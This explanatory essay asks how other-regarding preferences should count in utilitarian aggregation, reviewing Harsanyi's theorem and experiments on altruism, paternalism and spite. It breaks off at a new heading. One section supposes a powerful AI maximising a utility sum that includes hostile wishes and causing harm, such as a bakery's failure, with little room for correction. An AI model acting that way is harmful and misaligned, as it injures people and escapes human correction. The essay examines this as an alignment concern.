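# Whether people want others to get what they want, and how such preferences should count when everyone's utilities are added up

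## What does it mean for one person's utility to include another's?

An other-regarding preference is a preference about how another person fares or lives. Suppose Lena, an accountant, wants to leave her job and open a bakery. Her neighbour hopes she can, simply because she wants to. Her mother hopes she stays an accountant because she thinks a steady income is better for Lena, whatever Lena thinks. A man who once lost a lawsuit to Lena hopes the bakery opens and then fails, though he would gain nothing from it.

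To judge what would be best for a group, economists and philosophers often add up how well each option satisfies each member, so they must decide how to treat wishes like these. Lena's own wish goes into the sum. Including the neighbour's wish raises the bakery's total, and including the wish of the man from the lawsuit lowers it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called wishes like the neighbour's and the man's external preferences. Whether they belong in the sum depends partly on what the numbers in it mean.

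### Utility numbers and their scales

A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the person prefers. In the version that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Lena and her brother Tom have inherited a house. Lena would most like to sell it, and she thinks leaving it empty and demolishing it are equally bad. We can assign selling a utility of 1 and the other two outcomes 0. If she is indifferent between renting the house out for certain and a gamble with a 45% chance of a sale and a 55% chance of an empty house, then renting it out has a utility of 0.45 for her. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, build a whole scale this way, using fruit as their example.

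The choice of 1 and 0 for Lena's best and worst outcomes was arbitrary. The numbers 120, 65 and 20 describe the same preferences (multiply by 100, add 20), because letting the house still lies 45% of the way from her worst outcome to her best. The choice of scale is harmless for one person but not for two, as the house example shows once Tom has his own numbers.

| Option | Lena | Tom | Sum | Sum with Tom's numbers times ten | Sum after variance normalisation |
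|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 3.85 |
| Let | 0.45 | 1 | 1.45 | 10.45 | 3.92 |
| Leave empty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.41 |
| Demolish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selling narrowly wins on the plain sum. If Tom's numbers are multiplied by ten, his preferences stay the same, but letting wins easily. Adding a constant to his numbers would raise every option's total equally and leave the ranking unchanged. This is why the economist John Harsanyi held that a utilitarian needs comparable units but not comparable zero points, a distinction he sets out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008).

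Adding people's utilities therefore requires a normalisation, a rule for putting their utility functions on a common scale. Range normalisation rescales each function so that the person's worst outcome has utility 0 and her best has utility 1. Lena's and Tom's columns already have this form, so range normalisation favours selling. Variance normalisation rescales each function so that its variance (the average squared distance of the utilities from their mean) is the same for everyone. Tom's numbers lie closer to their mean than Lena's do, so this rule stretches his more than hers and favours letting.

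*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively favours normalising by variance, on the ground that it best captures the idea of giving everyone an equal say. It also quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who doubted range normalisation because other rules look just as symmetrical. Harsanyi was less worried about comparing utilities, since people do it all the time, for instance when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. He thought such judgements could be meaningful even though they are fallible, but he conceded that comparison may be impossible for some tastes, such as a passion for very esoteric abstract art. Either way, Lena's and Tom's preferences alone don't settle whether to sell, because somebody also has to judge how a gain for one compares with a gain for the other.

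### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities, rather than, say, looking only at whoever is worst off, is a theorem from Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The theorem has three assumptions. First, each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory: she can compare any two gambles, her comparisons don't run in circles, mixing the same third prospect into both gambles doesn't reverse her ranking, and any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its probability is small enough. Second, the group's ranking satisfies the same axioms. Third, a Pareto condition relates the group's ranking to the individuals' rankings.

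A Pareto improvement is a change that someone prefers and no one disprefers. In the strong form that Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, use, the group ranking must favour every Pareto improvement, and it must be indifferent wherever everybody is indifferent. The theorem then gives the group's utility as

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

where each u is one person's utility function, each w is a positive weight and c is a constant. (For the weights to be unique, each person must also care about some choice to which everyone else is indifferent.) Harsanyi's 1955 version assumed only the part about indifference, and so allowed weights of zero or below.

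Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's fruit example shows why the group's ranking adds up individual utilities. Ann likes apples best, Bob likes strawberries best, and both like coconuts least. In one coin flip, heads gives both their favourite fruit and tails gives both a coconut. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has an even chance of their favourite fruit in both flips, so neither prefers one flip to the other, and the group ranking must place them equally too. If the group value of two coconuts is zero, half the value of both getting their favourite must equal half the value of only Ann getting hers plus half the value of only Bob getting his. The value of both getting their favourite is therefore the sum of the other two values. When only Ann's fruit varies, the Pareto condition makes the group ranking follow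 hers, so her part of the sum is her utility times some constant. The same is true for Bob.

The argument doesn't determine how large the constants are. Someone who thinks that Ann's gains matter twice as much as Bob's can accept every premise. The weights also have no meaning apart from the scales, since doubling Bob's numbers and halving his weight leaves the group ranking unchanged. Karni and Weymark reach equal weights only by adding a further axiom. It requires the group to be indifferent when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength, measured on the 0-to-1 scale, and everyone else is indifferent. They acknowledge that using this scale is a normative judgement, and that it treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't.

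Some critics dispute the premises. Suppose Lena and Tom both want the same indivisible heirloom. Many people think it fairer to toss a coin than to simply give it to either of them. But a group ranking that obeys expected utility theory can't prefer the toss to both of its possible outcomes. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection in 1967, and it is still a reason to doubt that a group's ranking should obey the same axioms as a single person's.

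### Personal or total utility

The theorem has another gap, which matters more here than the missing weights. Someone's personal utility, v, measures how well an outcome satisfies her preferences about her own life. Her total utility, U, measures how well it satisfies all her preferences, including those about other people. In the simplest case, U is v plus a caring weight times someone else's utility. The weight is positive for goodwill and negative for hostility.

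Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle which of the two to sum. Karni and Weymark's statement of it requires only that each person rank the possible outcomes for society, so a person's ranking can depend partly on how Lena's bakery does. The coin-flip argument above assumed that Ann cares only about her own fruit, or at least that she doesn't care whether Bob's luck coincides with hers. But *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem without selfish preferences* (1986) proves the theorem without assuming selfishness. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk replace preferences with what is good for each person, and the mathematics works equally well.

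Adding up personal utilities can favour a different option from adding up total utilities. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, gives a two-person example where personal utility is happiness. Person 1 cares only about himself, while person 2 gives person 1's happiness a caring weight of 0.5. Option x gives them personal utilities of 2 and 7, and option y gives them 6 and 2, so the sum of personal utilities is higher under x, by 9 to 8. Person 2's total utility is 7 + 1 = 8 under x and 2 + 3 = 5 under y. Person 1's total utility equals his personal utility, so the sum of total utilities is higher under y, by 11 to 10. Oddly, person 2's concern for person 1 tips the sum towards y, even though she herself prefers x.

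The choice also changes what counts as a Pareto improvement. If Lena's bakery thrives and nobody's own life gets worse, that is a Pareto improvement when we count only personal preferences. It isn't one when we count total preferences, because the man from the lawsuit would rather it didn't thrive. If even one person had exactly the opposite of Lena's preferences, no Pareto improvements would exist, and the Pareto condition would settle very few comparisons. Ng reports that Harsanyi later recommended leaving all preferences about others, hostile or altruistic, out of the sum.

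### Four kinds of other-regarding preference

The neighbour's preference is benevolent: he wants Lena to be satisfied or to fare well. One can write his total utility as his own v plus, say, 0.2 times Lena's. (If he cares about her total utility instead, and she about his, the two definitions refer to each other in a circle.)

The mother's preference is paternalistic: she wants Lena to have what the mother thinks is good for her, whether or not Lena wants it. A caring weight on Lena's utility can't represent this preference, because the mother's total utility includes her own rating of Lena's life instead, and that rating can rise while Lena's satisfaction falls. Nobody can tell the mother's preference from the neighbour's while Lena is happy in accountancy, but the difference shows when Lena resigns.

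A comparative preference is about the gap between two people. A former classmate who envies Lena's income would be content if her own income rose or Lena's fell. Pride is the same concern in someone who is already ahead and wants to stay there. A hostile preference, like that of the man from the lawsuit, is a wish for another person to be worse off, for its own sake. A rival baker who hopes Lena fails because he wants her customers does not have a hostile preference, since he would be just as pleased if the customers came to him some other way.

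Envy and hostility are hard to tell apart by observing someone's choices. If a classmate adds to her own utility, v, half the amount by which it exceeds Lena's, her total is v + 0.5(v − Lena's v), or 1.5v minus half of Lena's. Dividing by 1.5 only changes the unit, and it gives v minus a third of Lena's, which is also the utility function of a hostile person with a caring weight of minus one third. The two would therefore always make the same choices, unless the classmate's concern fades once she has overtaken Lena, as one might expect of envy, while the hostile person still wants Lena to lose more. So the fact that someone paid to make another person poorer is not, by itself, evidence of a hostile preference.

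### What the numbers stand for

A utility function may represent what a person chooses, what she wants, or what is good for her. In Harsanyi's example, a compulsive hand-washer washes more or less voluntarily but against his true preferences, so his choice differs from what he wants. Ignorance has a similar effect, as when a patient picks the worse treatment because someone misinformed her about it. Harsanyi therefore wanted to use informed preferences, the ones a person would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it.

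What people want can differ from what is good for them, even when they are fully informed. Ng illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. Button A gives you a life of 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else on earth to hell. Button B gives you 999 trillion units and everyone else a very pleasant 100 trillion each. You will lose all memory of the world you left, so guilt over pressing A or pride in pressing B can't affect your happiness. A is therefore better for you, but Ng expects that most people would press B. If he is right, most people want something besides their own happiness.

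If utility represents choice, the kindness of Lena's neighbour enters his utility as soon as he acts on it, for instance by lending her money. The same holds for the man from the lawsuit if he spends money to hurt her. If utility represents what is good for each person, neither man's wish counts unless fulfilling it makes his own life go better, and whether it does is contested. Utility numbers also need not measure amounts of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, explaining an objection of Sen's, consider a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each then have a higher total utility (about 4.5) than two people with ten and zero (about 3.2), although total well-being is the same.

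### Why the choice matters for a powerful AI

In older AI safety writing, a "friendly AI" is a very capable system whose goals are good for the people it affects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, outlines a proposal for machines whose only objective is to serve human preferences. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post, concludes that such a machine would have to combine everyone's preferences into one utility function. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and thought longer. Officials can ignore an economist's sum of utilities when the result looks perverse, but a very powerful system might act on it, on a scale that leaves little room for correction. Most wishes about other people also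 have little effect at present. The man who lost his lawsuit can do very little about Lena's bakery, but a system that maximised a sum containing his total utility would count the bakery's failure as a small gain and would have the means to cause it.

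## Do people want others to get what they want?

Lena's neighbour wants her to have her bakery because she wants it. Counting how many people have wishes like his is hard, so economists have mostly studied the simpler question of whether people will give up money so that a stranger has more. Their main tool is the dictator game. The experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, a sum such as $10, and the dictator decides how much to pass to a second participant, who has no say. The two usually don't learn who the other is, so a dictator who cared only about money would keep it all.

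### How much people give to strangers

Most people in dictator games give something. In *Dictator games: a meta study* (2011), Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred experiments and found that dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average and that about 36% of them gave nothing. Those who gave something gave about 44% on average, close to an even split.

These averages depend on the dictator's other options. In some experiments she can also take money from the other participant. Engel found no significant effect of this option, but FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a reanalysis by Zhang and Ortmann (2014) that did find one. In John List's *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), about 70% of dictators gave something in the ordinary game, but only about 35% did when they could also take a dollar. This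 drop is odd if dictators care only about how much money each person ends up with, because someone who would rather give a dollar than give nothing should find taking a dollar even worse than giving nothing.

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether any utility function can describe dictators' choices. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens with an anonymous partner eight or more times. The number of tokens and their value to each person varied between decisions. In one decision, the dictator had 40 tokens, each worth 30 cents if she kept it and 10 cents if she passed it on. In another, she also had 40 tokens, but the values were reversed.

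If the students' choices maximise a utility function, they should satisfy a consistency condition called the generalised axiom of revealed preference (the GARP of the title). Suppose a student chooses division A when she could have had B, which suggests that she likes A at least as well. She breaks the condition if, in another decision, she chooses B when she could have had A with something to spare. The condition also rules out contradictions of this kind across longer chains of choices. Only three of the 176 students broke it by more than a small margin. Simulated students who chose at random broke it 78% of the time, even with only eight decisions, so few people would pass by luck.

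The students also passed on more when giving did more good. On average they passed on 12.8 of their 40 tokens when a token was worth three times as much to the partner, and 8 when it was worth three times as much to themselves. But they differed a lot. About 23% kept every token, 14% always gave both people the same amount, and 6% gave each token to whoever would get more money from it. The rest fell in between. If we treat money as utility, the students who kept everything have a caring weight of 0, and those who maximised the total have a caring weight of 1. No single weight describes those who split equally, because they care only about whoever has less.

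A utility function that fits someone's decisions in one session may not fit their decisions in the next. Andreoni and Miller expected the function to change with features of the situation, such as how anonymous the dictator is, and it seems to change when List gives dictators the option to take a dollar.

### Types of giver

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, estimated something very close to caring weights. They had 174 Swiss university students make a series of choices between two ways of dividing money, then fitted a statistical model that sorts people into types without assuming what the types are. A model with three types fitted best. The table shows how much a typical member of each type would pay to change the other person's payoff by a dollar. These amounts are caring weights measured in money, because someone with a caring weight of 0.2 will pay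 up to 20 cents to give the other person a dollar.

| Type | Share of students | When richer than the other | When poorer than the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | pays 86 cents to add $1 | pays 19 cents to add $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | pays 15 cents to add $1 | pays 7 cents to add $1 |
| Behindness averse | about 10% | pays nothing significant | pays 78 cents to remove $1 |

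Students of every type valued the other person's money more when they were ahead than when they were behind. Past kindness mattered less. A single utility function fitted to all the students implies that they would pay 33 cents to someone poorer, and at most 50 cents if that person had been kind to them before. The behindness-averse students resemble Lena's envious classmate, and a minority in Andreoni and Miller's experiment also gave up money to shrink a gap.

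None of the three types was purely selfish, although 23% of Andreoni and Miller's students had kept every token. The two results may well be compatible, because the cheapest giving Andreoni and Miller offered cost the dictator 25 cents for each dollar the partner received, and in most sessions it cost 33 cents. A student who would pay 15 cents but not 25 would have kept everything and looked purely selfish. The share of people who look selfish in an experiment therefore depends partly on how much it costs them to help. Bruhin and colleagues argue that help that requires little sacrifice matters anyway, because much of everyday life consists of acts like giving a stranger directions.

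The types also predicted what the same students did in other games, where they could return a partner's trust or reward and punish him. Predictions based only on a student's type were almost as good as those from a utility function estimated for that student alone. However, the model predicted that the behindness-averse students would never return anyone's trust, and they did so when it cost them a moderate amount.

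The shares in the table probably differ from those in the wider population. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study by Kerschbamer and Müller of about 3,500 people in a German internet panel, in which roughly two thirds disliked inequality whether they were richer or poorer than the other person. The Swiss students included no such group. Young and highly educated people seem to mind inequality less than others, and most laboratory participants are both.

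### Differences between countries

The Global Preference Survey comes closer to representing humanity. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, describe its results for 80,000 people, drawn from representative samples in 76 countries that together hold about 90% of the world's population. The interviewers measured altruism by asking people how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros, or a comparable local sum, and how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return. Falk and colleagues had picked these two questions from a larger set because the answers best predicted what people did in experiments with real money.

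Average altruism was highest in the group of the United States, Canada and Australia, at 0.26 standard deviations above the world mean, and lowest in Eastern Europe, at 0.22 below it. (A standard deviation is a typical distance between one person and the mean.) About 80% of pairs of countries showed a statistically significant difference. But differences between countries made up only 12.3% of the variation in altruism, so two people from the same country differ, on average, almost as much as two people picked from anywhere in the world.

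Wealth also seems to make little difference. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, reports on a *Psychological Bulletin* paper that found people of higher social class were only slightly more likely to act generously or cooperatively.

The survey's altruism score also correlates with behaviour outside the interview, including donating, volunteering, and helping strangers, friends and relatives. The survey's wording is a weakness here, because people who give to good causes give to what they themselves consider good. Lena's paternalistic mother could therefore score as highly as her benevolent neighbour.

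### Giving for the sake of having given

James Andreoni proposed in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990) that donors care both that the recipient has more and that they themselves have given. He called the satisfaction of giving a warm glow. In his model, a donor's utility is U(x, G, g), where x is what she spends on herself, G is the total the cause receives from everybody, and g is her own gift. A pure altruist cares only about x and G, so she doesn't mind who the money comes from. Someone with only a warm-glow motive cares about x and g, but not about how much the cause receives in total.

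A pure altruist and someone who also enjoys giving respond differently when the state taxes them to fund a charity they already support. Suppose Tom gives $10 a month to a food bank, and the state then taxes him an extra $4 a month and gives it to the same food bank. If Tom is a pure altruist, he will cut his gift to $6, which leaves him and the food bank where they were. If he also enjoys giving, he will cut it by less than $4.

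In *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, Crumpler and Grossman (2008) promised a fixed sum to a charity of each participant's choice, then reduced their own contribution by a dollar for every dollar the participant gave. A gift therefore saved the experimenters money and did nothing for the charity. About 57% of the participants gave anyway, and the average gift was about 20% of what they had. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and others may have felt that the donation ought to come from them, but it is hard to explain most of these gifts by a wish for the charity to have more money.

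Warm glow is probably not the only reason people give. The tokens' value to the partner mattered to Andreoni and Miller's students, and it wouldn't have if they had merely enjoyed handing tokens over. A defender of warm glow can reply that the glow is stronger when the gift does more good. The distinction between warm glow and benevolence matters for adding up utilities, because the wish to be a giver is about one's own life and so belongs to personal utility. If Lena's neighbour were moved only by warm glow, he would want to lend her the money himself and would gain nothing if her bank lent it instead, whereas a benevolent neighbour would be happy either way.

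### Preferring not to know

Some people who share when they can see the consequences would rather not see them. Dana, Weber and Kuang called the opportunity for selfishness that this ignorance creates "moral wiggle room", and tested it in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*, a later experiment on the same theme, describes their design and results. In the ordinary version, the dictator could take $6 and leave the recipient $1, or take $5 and leave $5. Only 26% of dictators took the $6.

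In the other version, dictators saw their own payoff from each option but not the recipient's. The recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, the $6 option was also better for the recipient. Dictators could find out for free which was the case, but only 56% did, and 63% made the selfish choice.

A stable caring weight can't easily explain this. Suppose a dictator's utility is her own money plus w times the recipient's. With full information, she prefers the even split if 5 + 5w > 6 + w, or w > 1/4. By that standard, 74% of the dictators in the ordinary version had a weight above a quarter. Without information, the recipient gets $3 on average from either option, so the dictator might as well take the $6. Looking lets her switch to the even split in the half of cases where she would prefer it, and each switch raises her utility by 4w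 − 1. That is positive whenever w is above a quarter, so roughly 74% should have looked, but only 56% did. The original experiment had only a few dozen dictators, so the exact size of that gap is unreliable.

The effect itself has held up in a much larger sample. Molho, Soraperra and colleagues (2025), in *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, compared people who received information about how their choices affected others with people who could avoid it. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and 7,978 people took part. Those who received the information behaved more generously, and the difference was largest among people prone to guilt.

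Some people will even pay to get out of the situation altogether. In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let dictators leave a $10 game with $9. If they left, the recipient got nothing and never heard that there had been a game. About a third left. A selfish dictator would do better to stay and keep $10, and a benevolent one to stay, keep $9 and pass on $1. Those who left gave up a dollar, apparently to avoid disappointing someone or having to decide.

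Caviola and Faulmüller (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy in economic games*, argue from results like these that people mainly pursue their own interests as long as they can still appear fair to others, and even to themselves. The evidence that people give in order to appear fair to others is mixed. In two experiments that Andreoni and Miller cite, not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, and average giving was only 9.2% and 15%, compared with 23% among Andreoni and Miller's own students. But Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, pooled 134 results from 117 papers and found only a small correlation (0.14) between being visible to others and behaving generously. In Molho and colleagues' experiment, being visible to strangers made almost no difference. Molho (2025) adds that an audience who could remember and act on what they saw might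 matter far more.

So guilt and self-image probably explain more of the wiggling than reputation does, at least among strangers, but they may not explain all of it. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* tests the wish to avoid looking selfish against other possible motives and reports evidence for several. Guilt is also compatible with concern for the recipient, since people rarely feel guilty about harming someone whose interests they think don't matter. But wanting to avoid guilt is different from wanting the recipient to be satisfied, because a person can avoid guilt by not finding out how her choice affects the recipient.

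### Respecting the recipient's wishes or overriding them

Dictator games can't separate benevolent preferences from paternalistic ones, because recipients nearly always want more money and dictators know it. To separate them, an experimenter needs a case where the donor may think the recipient would be better off with something other than what the recipient wants.

*Is Altruism Paternalistic?* (Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist, 2007) reports an experiment in which people preferred giving nicotine patches to giving money when the recipients were smokers with diabetes. Some dictators, the participants who decided how much to give, could give money, and others could give patches. A smoker who wants patches can buy them with the money, and one who doesn't can buy something else. So if a donor wants the smoker to have whatever the smoker wants, money is at least as good a gift. But dictators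 gave about 40% more when the gift was patches. When other dictators could give both, more than 90% of what they gave was patches.

These donors behaved like Lena's mother. The experiment can't rule out one defense of them, which is that smokers often wish they could stop, so patches serve their informed preferences, in Harsanyi's sense, and override only their momentary ones.

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, make this defence look weaker as a general account. In their experiments, one participant decided which payments another could choose between, for instance a smaller amount soon or a larger amount later. Many removed the smaller, earlier payment, even when they could have given advice instead, and they believed that they were helping. They also removed it when both payments lay in the future, so a wish to protect the chooser from the temptation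 of immediate cash does not explain all of these removals.

People who removed options acted as if they wanted others to live up to the standards they aspired to themselves. They didn't seem to be guarding others from weaknesses they knew in themselves, because they didn't remove the options they wished they could resist in their own choices. Those who restricted choices in the laboratory were also more likely to support real paternalistic policies.

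So the helpers in these experiments commonly meant well, but they often wanted the other person to live well by the helper's own standards. The helpers didn't know the people they were helping in either experiment. People might defer more to someone whose tastes and plans they know, or they might interfere more because they have more at stake. Lena's mother knows her very well and still hopes she won't open the bakery.

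### The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis

A more hopeful online essay, *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, proposes that people have a distinct motive to see others get what they want, in the way those others would like to get it. The author, who has no interest in dolls, is pleased when a friend who collects them gets a new one, and would want to know if she lost interest in them, so as to please her better. The motive differs from paternalism because what the author wants for the friend changes when her wishes do.

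The essay traces the motive to an ability that people need anyway. To get along with others, we constantly predict what they want and how they will react. Two people carrying a table across a room can work out who should take which end without speaking, because each has some idea of what suits the other. According to the hypothesis, we care about someone when we also find it rewarding in itself that she gets what we predict she wants. The author thinks this happens weakly even with strangers, for example when we hold a door for someone in a city we will never visit again.

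Other motives can block our desire for others to get what they want, such as when we feel jealous or insecure, or when the other person wants to hurt us. The essay grants that evolution shaped the complicated rules about when envy, fear or hatred takes over, but holds that the desire itself is simple. It contrasts this view with *Niceness is Unnatural*, which argues that human kindness depends heavily on the particular conditions in which our ancestors lived. If the hypothesis is right, an AI that can predict what people want already has most of what it needs to want them to get it.

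But people often predict someone's wishes without caring about them. The essay describes a servant who hates a despot but must predict his wishes to avoid punishment. The servant can predict as well as a friend can, so caring must require a further step, and the essay doesn't explain how that step works. It argues from everyday life and introspection, without an experiment of its own. One reader objected that introspection is a poor guide here, since kindness could feel simple even if complicated machinery in the brain produces it.

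The experiments fit some parts of the hypothesis better than others. Most people will give up something for a stranger who can't repay them, as the hypothesis predicts, but warm glow or guilt could also explain this. The students in Bruhin and colleagues' experiments cared less about the other person's money when they had less than that person. One could describe this equally well as envy blocking kindness or as the students caring about the gap between the two payoffs all along.

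Wilful ignorance is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that people want others to get what they want. Someone with the author's attitude to the doll collector wants to know what would please the other person, but close to half of the dictators in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment turned down free information about what their choice would do to the recipient. A defender can say that self-interest blocked the motive in those cases. That may be true, but the hypothesis becomes harder to test as its defenders allow more motives to block this one and say less about when they do.

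The nicotine patches raise a different problem. The essay accepts that people sometimes override the wishes of a young child or a mentally ill person, assuming that this person would later be grateful. But many people also overrode the wishes of the smokers and of the participants who chose between payments, who were neither young children nor mentally ill. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, since the same person can have both benevolent and paternalistic motives. It does suggest that the paternalistic motive often outweighs the benevolent one, even when the helper has nothing to gain and no reason for jealousy.

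In a more direct test, the experimenter could tell a donor what the recipient wants when the donor thinks something else would be better for her, then vary the recipient's wishes and see whether the gift changes too. Testing friends as well as strangers would also help, because the hypothesis is mainly about people we care for, and most of the evidence concerns people who have never met.

### Friends, relatives and larger sums

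People give more to their friends. Leider, Möbius and colleagues (2009), in *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*, ran online dictator games among Harvard undergraduates whose friendships they had mapped. When the recipient would never learn who had given the money, so the giver couldn't expect anything back, students gave 52% more to friends than to random strangers. The prospect of future dealings with the friend raised giving by a further 24% when a gift was worth more to the friend than it cost the giver. So most of the extra generosity didn't depend on getting something in return.

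Findings about strangers don't always carry over to friends. *Gender and other moderators of giving in the dictator game*, a meta-analysis of 136 experimental conditions, found that women give more than men when the recipient is a stranger or a distant acquaintance, but less when the recipient is a close friend. There is less evidence about relatives. People with high altruism scores in the Global Preference Survey help friends and relatives more, but the survey doesn't record whether the recipients get the help they ask for. A larger caring weight also doesn't indicate benevolence rather than paternalism, since parents who care a great deal about a child may be the ones who interfere most.

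Most people probably care a little about strangers. They will help when it takes little effort or sacrifice and they can see that it helps, but they would help considerably less if they could easily look away. Nearly all the experiments use money, so it remains mostly untested whether people want strangers to get what those strangers want or what is good for them.

The sums are also small. In the first four of Andreoni and Miller's five sessions, students earned $9.60 on average, and they were dividing money that an experimenter had just given them. Someone who shares a windfall of a few dollars with a stranger might not share a month's wages. The survey by Falk and colleagues was not limited to students, but its questions were about imaginary money.

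One study suggests that people are still generous when the sums are large. Dwyer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, followed 200 people in seven countries who had each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors, with almost no conditions. On average they spent more than $6,400 of it on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity. The half who had to post their spending on Twitter were about as generous as the half who kept it private. However, the money was a windfall, and people may feel that they should pass on some of a large gift. The figures also show only how much participants spent on others, not whether those people got what they wanted, so a parent who paid for a daughter's accountancy course would count as generous even if the daughter wanted an oven.

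## How common is the wish that others be worse off?

The man who lost a lawsuit to Lena would like her bakery to fail, although he would gain nothing from it. Economists look for wishes like his with a reversed dictator game, in which participants can destroy some of a stranger's money and nobody gets what they destroy. Someone who cares only about her own income has no reason to do this, especially if she has to pay for it.

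*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants, who destroyed other participants' money in about 30% of the cases where they could. People do this for at least four reasons. Some are envious and want to close a gap, some are retaliating or striking first because they expect to be attacked, some think the victim deserves it, and some may simply enjoy doing harm. The 30% figure is therefore not the share of people with hostile preferences. The rate also depends heavily on the game: it was 60% in vendetta games, where two players take turns stealing from each other at a cost, and 14% in games where members of a group can punish each other and then punish the punishers.

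### Burning money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four. Everyone first earned money by placing bets. Two people in each group also received extra money, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and the whole group knew this. When the betting ended, those two had about £11 each on average and the other two about £6. Each participant could then pay to destroy the others' money, at between 2p and 25p per pound destroyed, depending on the session. Of the participants, 62.5% did so, and the average participant lost almost half of their earnings.

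People burned less money at 25p per pound than at lower prices, but just as many of them burned some. If each burner had a fixed negative caring weight, the number of burners should have fallen as the price rose, since someone with a weight of −0.1 would burn at 5p but not at 25p. Either nearly all of them would have paid more than 25p, or they weren't weighing the cost against the harm in this way.

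Participants probably had several motives. The poorer ones mostly went after money others had received as gifts, and much less after winnings from bets, which suggests that they minded the unfairness as well as the gap. The richer participants did the opposite. One explained afterwards that the others were bound to attack such a lucky winner, so it made sense to attack first. Zizzo and Oswald concede that their experiment can't cleanly separate these motives, because the richer participants were nearly always the ones who had received gifts.

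A follow-up, *Fear the evil eye*, weakened the case that people burn money to retaliate. Everyone decided what to burn, but only one person's decision, picked at random, took effect. If your decision counted, nobody else's did, so there was nothing to retaliate against except the others' intentions. Almost half of the participants still burned money.

### Destroying money in secret

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove the motive of envy as well. They paid 40 Dutch students to evaluate magazine advertisements, paired them anonymously, and let each one destroy, for free, up to 80 cents of the other's pay after every round. The amount of work varied at random, so both members of a pair could expect to earn the same on average.

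In the open version, students could see exactly what their partner had destroyed, and they destroyed something in 8.5% of decisions. In the hidden version, chance also destroyed between nothing and €1.60 each round, so victims usually couldn't tell how much of the loss their partner had caused. Students in this version destroyed something in 39.4% of decisions. Those who had earned little were no more destructive than the rest, which is evidence against envy as the motive. In the open version, destruction faded after the early rounds but rose sharply in the last one, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that students had held back out of fear of retaliation rather than kindness.

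These are shares of decisions, so a few very destructive students could account for many of them. The students also met the same partner eight or ten times, so feuds could have developed. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) therefore had each participant decide only once and pay for any destruction. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of such experiments, reports that in the version published in 2011, 10% of participants destroyed money in the open condition and 25.8% did when chance might have destroyed it anyway. The excuse that chance provides seems to work much as ignorance does in the dictator games of Dana, Weber and Kuang, where people behaved more selfishly if they could avoid seeing the consequences.

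Abbink and Herrmann also asked participants whether they expected the other person to destroy their money. Among those who destroyed the other person's money, 85.7% expected the same in return in the open condition and 56.3% in the hidden one. So between 1% and 2% of all participants in the open condition, and about 11% in the hidden one, destroyed the money of someone they didn't expect to destroy theirs. These figures may understate spite, because some people may have justified their choice by convincing themselves that the other person would do the same.

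People evidently don't need to envy others to destroy their income. The supplementary tables to the meta-analysis *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior* report a destruction rate of 33% in joy-of-destruction games, which start from equal incomes, and 22% in money-burning games, many of which start from unequal ones. The two sets of experiments differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't show that equality makes people nastier.

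### Punishing people who contributed

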